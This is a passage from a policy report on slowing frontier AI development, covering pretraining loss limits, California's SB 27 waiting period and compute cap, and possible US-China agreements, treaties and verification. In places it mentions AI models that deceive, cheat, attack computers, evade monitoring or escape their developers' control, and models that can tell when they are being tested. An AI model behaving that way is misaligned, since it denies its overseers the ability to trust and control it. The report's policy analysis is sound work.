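2. Each developer tests its models during pretraining and stops before crossing the limit.
3. Developers may continue once they reach a safety milestone they have named in advance. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.
4. They then set the next limit and the next milestone.

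The negotiators would have to be quick. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models since February, loss falls by 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window, in about seven weeks. At the earlier rate, the same drop would have taken eleven months. If companies spent two months arguing about which end of the window to choose, their models could cross all of it.

They would also need a common unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second company seems far beyond the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference if everyone used the same text.

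Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, so it can rank models in the wrong order. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples, which use Anthropic's combined score for capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

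A company could also cheat easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear well within the limit. Kaplan thinks companies could also game a broad capability score, but less easily.

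Kaplan expects even honest companies to respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. If they did, their models might improve abruptly once the companies passed the milestone.

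Despite this, Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than the amount of computing power used in training, because companies keep learning to do more with the same amount. He would combine it with measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary limit on loss would do some good, but less than other ways of pacing development. Loss seems most useful as an early warning that can prompt a closer look at a model before training is finished. A company that reports a reassuring figure should still undergo the other tests.

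### Waiting before a model joins the research

Limits can also apply to how companies use a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

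Anthropic adopted a 14-day version at once, as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These are real but small concessions by a company in a close race. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days.

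The real delay could be even shorter. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's simulation. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is short because the company continues its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

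These results come from a simulation with many guessed inputs, but the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on those inputs. A waiting period makes researchers use older tools, so its effect depends on how much better the new tools are. A two-month-old model is almost as good as a new one when models improve slowly, but it may be much worse when AI is rapidly improving itself. A waiting period therefore slows research little today, but would slow it more during the rapid self-improvement that people worried about runaway progress fear most.

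### California's recommendations and bills

California was already preparing to make some of this compulsory. On 18 November the state published the recommendations that Governor Newsom had ordered in September. Hashim and colleagues report that the recommendations include independent monitors inside AI companies, a power to cap self-improvement, and emergency shutdown orders if a catastrophe is imminent. On 19 November Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

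California lawmakers introduced a group of AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. They include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) identifies the moratorium bill as SB 11 but focuses on two others, AB 1 and SB 27. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, co-sponsors both.

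AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, strengthens the existing law SB 53 by adding embedded evaluators, toughening enforcement, and treating AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. It also lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took fewer operations than that, and in many cases far fewer, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, as reported in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

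SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would slow development directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that its main limits apply to a developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay. (They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and support the bill.)

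| Date | What SB 27 would start |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | A cap on the share of computing power used for AI research, and a delay before new models may be used in it |
| July 2027 | Power for the state's emergency services office to limit progress in other ways, or to require a minimum amount of computing power for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent checks of the companies' reports |

Each month, the reports would show how each company divides its computing power among reducing risk, doing research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

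### How the cap would work

The cap covers computing power used for training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its computing power for research and the law allows 30. It would have to halve its research computing, and could use the rest to serve customers or make its models safer. In the simple model Cotra used to interpret METR's findings, halving the computing power for experiments while keeping the same researchers slows algorithmic progress by about 29 per cent. The cap would slow it further by leaving less computing power for AI agents, and would also leave less for training new models.

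But a percentage cap doesn't limit the total amount of computing power. If the company doubles the number of chips it owns, 30 per cent of the new total equals 60 per cent of the old one, which is as much as it used before the cap. Because computing power is growing so fast, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage. Focal News reports that the emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

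The cap would also affect companies unequally. A company with many customers can move chips from research to paid use, while one with few customers might have to rent its chips out or leave them idle. Lifland and colleagues also object that the bill lets each developer choose how to count its operations. A company with several types of chip could assign them to jobs in whatever way makes its research share look smallest.

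### How the delay would work

The second limit is a compulsory version of the waiting period. For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, its developer may only train it, test it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how the developer builds or trains frontier models. The bill also leaves the length of this period blank. If it were 60 days, a company that finished a model on 1 May could serve it to customers immediately but could not use it for such research until 30 June.

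The waiting period runs from the last change to the weights, so a company can't start it with a half-finished model and keep improving the model while it waits. But a company that retrains its model on day 50 to fix a safety problem has to wait another 60 days. The law might need an exception for safety fixes, which some companies would try to use for other changes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a different rule, under which companies could use a model for their own AI research only after making it public. That would narrow the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears it would create perverse incentives. For example, a company eager to use a dangerous model would have a reason to release it. SB 27's delay avoids this incentive because releasing a model doesn't shorten the wait.

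Lifland and colleagues favour using the cap and the delay together. The cap would have a strong effect immediately, and the delay would matter more after AI had taken over research. They think the bill might gain about a year if everything went well, but they want changes first.

Their main worry is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with these smaller models, which are improving fast. On the trend from 2012 to 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be matched eight months later with half as much. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough that, under a delay of several months, a new model below the threshold would beat the older, larger model still available. A company might also spend so little on larger models that it falls below the $1 billion line and escapes the cap.

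Developers could also get around the rules by outsourcing. A start-up that isn't a very large developer could use the newest model for AI research without waiting, and its discoveries might then reach the company that made the model.

Companies that break the rules may also find the penalties affordable. Fines could reach $1 million a day per violation or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill doesn't yet give the percentage. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year for each violation, while Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public. The percentage is therefore one of the most important figures missing from the bill, after the cap and the delay.

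### Two-thirds by April

The main work of California's legislative session begins on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. That leaves 87 days for both chambers to pass SB 27 and for the governor to sign it before 1 April. A bill that passes in 2027 by a simple majority would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. To take effect immediately, it needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members.

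Kokotajlo's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is now May 2027. On that forecast, even an April start leaves very little time, and a January 2028 start is probably too late. The combined forecast used earlier in this report, however, gives a 70 per cent chance that AI research will not yet be automated at the start of 2028.

If supporters fall short of two-thirds, they can drop the urgency clause and seek a simple majority instead. Trying for two-thirds therefore loses them little unless they weaken the bill to win the extra votes. Suppose the full bill would reduce risk by 4 points and has a 50 per cent chance of passing by a simple majority, while a weaker one would reduce it by 2 points and has a 40 per cent chance of getting two-thirds. Suppose also that either law is useless once research is automated. The combined forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that the full bill would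 take effect before then, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 4, or 1.4 points. With a 5 per cent chance of automation before April, the weaker bill is worth 0.4 × 0.95 × 2, or about 0.8.

Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of automation by the end of 2027, and a 10 per cent chance before April, gets the opposite answer, because the full bill is worth 0.4 points and the weaker one about 0.7. Allies who agree on every detail of the policy could therefore disagree about whether to accept a compromise in February.

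### Why states may still be the best chance

Lawmakers introduced the December bills less than three weeks after Hashim and colleagues made their recommendations, which strengthens the case for relying on the states. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly welcomed the bills. Mowshowitz fears that SB 27 will be poorly implemented and would not have supported it a year ago for that reason, but he supports it now because waiting seems riskier.

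The work is also neglected. Jurkovic estimates that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, which surprised Moses. If that is roughly right, funding five more would increase the total by a third, and those people could help settle the details the bill leaves open, which its effect depends on.

Congress could override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it, and the new Congress meets on 3 January. If Congress is too slow to pass a safety law in time, it may also be too slow to pass an override. The Justice Department's task force may be the more immediate danger, since a court could suspend a state law within weeks of its taking effect.

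Federal action wouldn't have to weaken California's rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, which ordinarily leaves states free to demand more. AI companies may prefer a ceiling, which states could not exceed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, says that federal override should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on matters such as child safety. But the policy would let a federal law displace state rules on the safety functions that the law covers. A company can therefore sincerely support pacing and still want a federal law to replace California's pacing rules.

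Some people expect developers to leave California, but whether leaving would help them depends on the law's final wording. If the law applies to any company that serves Californian customers, leaving the state means giving those customers up. If it applies only to research done in California, companies could move the research. But moving thousands of specialists would take time, and some would resign rather than go. On short timelines, a company might lose more research time by moving than by complying.

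Foreign competition is a more serious objection. In August, David Sacks, a critic of AI regulation, wrote that an approval agency for AI would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026). SB 27 wouldn't require approval for each model, and companies could keep selling new ones. But it would slow American research without slowing Chinese research, so how long a state slowdown stays useful depends on the size of the American lead. Lifland accepts this and would use the time to seek a deal with China.

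Supporters of a slowdown also have to say how they would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. Lifland and colleagues would also use the time to guard against a small group gaining too much power.

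SB 27 does not yet guarantee any of this. The cap takes computing power away from research, but a company could give all of that power to paying customers. The emergency services office could require a minimum for safety from July, three months after the cap begins. Until then, much depends on companies' choices. Before April, they could publish the experiments they would run during a slowdown and the results that would persuade them to speed up again, which would make their intentions easier to judge.

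## Reaching agreements between governments

A slowdown that California imposes on its own companies is useful only until developers elsewhere catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between two governments could therefore delay development several times as long as a law in one country. But negotiations take time, and the agreement may come too late if AI research is automated before they finish.

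### Five kinds of agreement

The lead times in this table are rough estimates, based mostly on how long governments took over earlier agreements.

| Agreement | Who must agree | Lead time | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis contacts | Two governments | Weeks to months | An accident that looks like an attack |
| Shared tests and incident reports | Scientists, developers and technical agencies | Months to a year | Repeated failures that someone else has already seen |
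| Parallel national rules | Each government separately | One to three years | Companies cutting safety to keep up with foreign rivals |
| A narrow ban | The few countries able to do the banned thing | Months if the ground is prepared, otherwise years | One specific danger |
| A treaty limiting development | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | Two to five years or more | Superintelligence before anyone can control it |

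Governments can set up crisis contacts quickly because neither side gives anything up, though these contacts don't slow anyone's AI research. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese leaders might have only hours to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack, and a trusted line would let American officials explain. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and it was working ten weeks later.

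Parallel rules avoid the need for a treaty, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Each government regulates its own companies, and either could write its law to take effect only when the other passes a similar one. But either government can quietly stop enforcing its rules.

A narrow ban works best when both sides fear the same thing. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement could prevent a terrible accident, but it would do nothing about an AI company that loses control of its own research. A ban on AI that trains its successors without human approval would address that risk more directly, but it would be much harder to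 verify because the training could happen unseen inside a company.

### Why some treaties were quick

Diplomats often say that treaties take years. The record is more mixed.

| Agreement | First serious proposals or talks | Decisive negotiations | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1955 | 15 to 25 July 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | August 1965 to July 1968 | March 1970 |
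| Montreal Protocol | 1977 | December 1986 to September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Drafting to take two years from November 2026 | Unknown |

The test ban talks had stalled over inspections. With the instruments of the time, scientists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space with its own equipment, so neither had to let inspectors in. Only three governments negotiated the treaty, and their leaders had recently come close to nuclear war.

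The ten days of negotiation therefore drew on eight years of argument and technical work, but they produced only a limited treaty. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all underground. France and China did not sign. A narrow AI agreement could have the same weakness. If governments banned only the largest training runs, companies could put more effort into smaller runs and better methods.

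The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was fairly quick for other reasons. Large producers expected to sell substitutes. The first version required only a freeze and then a 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals, and governments tightened it three years later. It came into force once 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a reluctant minority couldn't hold it up. AI has no obvious substitute. A company that hopes to build superintelligence cannot make the same money from a safer product, although it could keep selling its existing models.

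The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer because it required most of the world to give up nuclear weapons while five countries kept theirs. The other countries wanted something in return, including access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty that left two countries in charge would face the same demand.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have been the slowest of all. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The forum works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and its members include some of the countries with the most to lose from strict rules.

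If talks on limiting AI development opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, the limits would take effect in about February 2029. The combined forecast used earlier gives a 52 per cent chance that AI research will be automated before then. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the limits would take effect in August 2031. At the pace of the final test ban talks, they would take effect at the end of March 2027, when the chance of automation is still about 5 per cent. An official who thinks time is short should therefore look for an agreement with few parties that each side can check for itself, and leave the hardest questions for later.

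### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have begun with crisis communication. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

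The American and Chinese governments don't yet use the same words for the subject. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one refers throughout to AI. The difference may only be branding, but safety researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something much narrower than AI, and an agreement to limit superintelligence would be very different from an agreement to limit AI.

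Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Technical staff could settle these details in weeks. For instance, they could agree that each side will send a warning within 12 hours if an AI system attacks computers in the other's territory or escapes its developer's control, and will name an official who can answer questions at any hour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.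 In an emergency, officials could easily distrust a channel that nobody has used before.

Trump and Xi have said little about limits on AI. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

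Three days before that meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese users rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new curbs to strain relations. The dispute over chips makes an agreement harder, but it also gives the two sides something to bargain over. The United States could offer easier access to chips monitored by inspectors if China agreed to limit training. But American officials would have to give up part of the lead they regard as their best protection. The leaders' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

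### The United Nations and the G20

Other governments can help prepare an agreement even though they cannot make the two leading powers accept it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue includes countries that have no frontier companies but would still be affected by AI. It cannot impose rules, and its size makes it a poor place to negotiate a quick deal.

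The G20 group of large economies is smaller and includes both the United States and China. The United Kingdom holds its presidency in 2027 and wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, and for incident reporting and independent safety checks. In a written answer on 27 November, the government told MPs that it would give full details of its priorities after the Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

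Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the presidency as a chance to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That condition will probably determine how much the compact contains. G20 declarations require consensus and are not binding, so any text that Trump and Xi both accept is likely to be mild. It could still help modestly, for example by making it normal for companies to report incidents. G20 leaders usually sign declarations at a summit near the end of the year, and the combined forecast gives a 30 per cent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2027. British officials who take that risk seriously could seek agreement on incident reporting in the spring and leave the rest for the summit.

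### What rivals already share

Scientists have moved faster than their governments toward international agreement on AI safety. Singapore brought AI researchers together for two days in May 2026, and by July they had published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

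Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of what they learn about managing AI's risks at "little to no competitive cost", at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. Their priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it
- filters that keep information about weapons out of training data
- shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI
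- ways to check oversight that a company has handed over to AI systems

The reason for sharing differs from case to case. A filter that removes instructions for making a virus protects Chinese and American cities equally, whoever trained the model, and doesn't help either country build a better model. Open-weight models spread across borders and nobody can recall them, so every country has an interest in how well developers test them before release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

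Some safety work is harder to share. A hard test of a model's ability to attack computers can also be used as training for such attacks. A method that makes models more reliable also helps the developer sell them. Checking AI that oversees other AI, the priority most relevant to automated research, may require companies to explain how they organise their own research.

The consensus is not binding. Contributors took part as individuals, and the document describes itself as scientific rather than as policy. It is useful to planners because Chinese and American specialists now have a common list of problems and know whom to contact. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban negotiators when they met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear explosions, five years before the negotiators needed that work.

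### A treaty that halts development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want much more. They have drafted a complete agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which they think could take decades. It follows earlier drafts such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

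The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, which could add other members. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Coalition members would limit the number of operations (FLOP) in each training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors it |
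| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit is low. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the California bill AB 1 would regulate only models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI, and the draft makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, someone with 16 of them could secretly train a modest model of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

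The most controversial part of the draft treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a treaty that limited only chips would slowly stop working. A permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After four years, it would match a run that takes 81 times as much computing power today, and the 16 unmonitored chips could do the work of almost 1,300 today. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about the ban, but think it feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

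Countries outside the coalition would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, and if those failed, members could act to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and imposing heavy costs on industry. It could also help authoritarian governments by giving them reasons to track researchers and computers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see the agreement as decades of surveillance to guard against a distant danger.

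Another problem has become worse since the draft treaty was published in November 2025. The draft was meant to get governments to stop before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. Such a system would be dangerous even without further training, so inspectors would also have to control how people use it. A year after the draft was published, METR's study suggested that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Models probably can't substantially automate AI research yet, but if governments took another two years to agree, they would likely need a more intrusive treaty than the current draft. The draft also includes a gradual version, which begins with openness and confidence-building and adds limits as political support grows, but this would be harder to complete in time, even though it is easier to start.

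### A treaty that slows development

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, also depends on American and Chinese action, but it slows AI instead of halting it. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without that action. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads the plan as a claim that governments need a treaty on computing power because companies' voluntary promises will not be enough.

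Life under Plan A would be very different from life under a halt. Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, but in the plan's own economic model the average person's real wealth still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, helped by a "Citizen's Dividend". These figures are speculative, but a treaty is easier to defend politically if voters expect it to make them rich than if they expect to make sacrifices.

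The designs also differ on research, which Plan A makes public, while Scher and colleagues would stop any that is dangerous. Openness reduces the fear that a rival has made a secret breakthrough and lets outsiders find mistakes. But it also helps countries outside the agreement build better AI, so Plan A relies heavily on controlling chips. A slowdown gives cheats less of an advantage than a complete halt. Under a halt, even slow secret progress would put a cheat ahead, but if everyone else's AI keeps improving, a secret project must move faster than the permitted rate to gain much.

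One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario's weak point was its politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and connect it with China, which most politicians do not do now. The reader also asked why a government that believed this would leave the AI companies in private hands, when taking them over might be more popular with voters than a complicated treaty. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that such a strange document could persuade policymakers.

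The group's own later forecasts make its timetable harder to defend. The forecasters now expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete during 2027. If that happens, leaders who accepted the idea in 2028 would start negotiating too late to prepare for it.

### Race, threaten or agree

Many American officials think the country should simply stay ahead. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because it would help China catch up. Bessent calls American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Supporters of this view add that China might cheat, that checking would be unreliable, and that a treaty could not be ready by 2027.

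Their opponents reply that a race is dangerous even for the winner. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses control first. A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose American leaders value winning the race safely at 100, shared and limited development at 60, a safe Chinese victory at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. They expect an 80 per cent chance of winning, and think an agreement would still leave a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If *r* is the risk of catastrophe in a race:

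value of racing = (1 − *r*) × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = (1 − *r*) × 84

value of an agreement = 0.9 × 60 = 54

Racing is better if the risk is below about 36 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the agreement collapses, leaving the United States in a race that it has only a 60 per cent chance of winning, the threshold rises to about 41 per cent. Even a 60 per cent chance of collapse raises it only to 50 per cent. But if American leaders valued the shared outcome at 80 instead of 60, and expected the agreement to hold, the threshold would fall to 14 per cent.

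With these numbers, distrust matters less than judgements about how dangerous a race would be and how bad it would be to share power with China. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and that 38 per cent of researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who accepted those estimates and the original values would race. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, which amounts to rating extinction far worse than a Chinese victory. Most people would probably agree if officials put the question that way.

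By the same calculation, if China has a 20 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth no more than 36 to it, so it prefers the agreement even if racing is perfectly safe. This may help to explain why Xi is keener on coordination than Trump, and it gives Americans some reason to suspect that China hopes to use the pause to catch up. If China did close half the gap, its chance of winning would rise and it would be more tempted to leave the agreement. A lasting agreement would therefore need to stop the follower's progress as firmly as the leader's.

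Deterrence is a third possibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which each major power threatens to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. Each side slows down because it fears sabotage, so governments don't need to sign an agreement.

Deterrence works only if a country can see the dangerous step in time. Unlike a missile launch, a research advance is hard to see from outside because the computers look the same. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's pace. A government relying on spies might miss the step, or attack over a false alarm. Deterrence also gives countries a reason to hide or harden their data centres, which makes the next judgement harder. If both sides defined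 the forbidden step and let each other look for it, the threats would be safer and more believable, but the two sides would then already have most of an agreement. Scher and colleagues likewise keep the option of disrupting a rogue project, as a last resort under rules that members know in advance.

### Preparing before a crisis

None of the designs has political support today. Their supporters acknowledge this and expect any change to be sudden. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis, though undesirable, could lead to lasting international rules if decision-makers had prepared. It recommends writing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and separate modules that governments could adopt quickly, and agreeing beforehand on red lines for unacceptable risks.

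The test ban supports this advice but also gives reason for caution. The Cuban missile crisis made leaders willing to sign, but they signed only the part of the ban that negotiators already understood and each side could monitor alone. Leaders who want to act within weeks of an AI disaster will probably also choose from whatever agreements are ready. If only a ban on autonomous weapons is ready, they may adopt it even if the disaster came from automated research.

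A funder with a year could therefore pay small teams in both countries to draft short agreements on AI research, such as a 90-day freeze on training new frontier models that either government could extend. Such a freeze needs no Senate vote if the president already has authority over the companies, and it can lapse without humiliating either government. The teams would need former officials who know what each government could accept, and lawyers who know which existing powers it could use. They should also test the drafts in exercises with serving officials, who won't have time to read a long document when an agreement is needed. The value of a freeze would depend on whether each side could tell within the 90 days that the other had stopped.

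## Checking that an agreement is kept

During a 90-day freeze, the American and Chinese governments would each want to know whether the other country's companies had stopped training new models. The evidence they could look for depends on what the agreement limits.

### What each kind of limit leaves behind

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to check. A large run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, with power, cooling and fast connections between them. This makes computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

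A limit on the total computing power used for research, like the cap in California's SB 27, is much harder to check from outside. Experiments can run on the same chips that serve customers, so inspectors need a company's records of which jobs ran where. Many experiments are also tiny. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at a larger scale.

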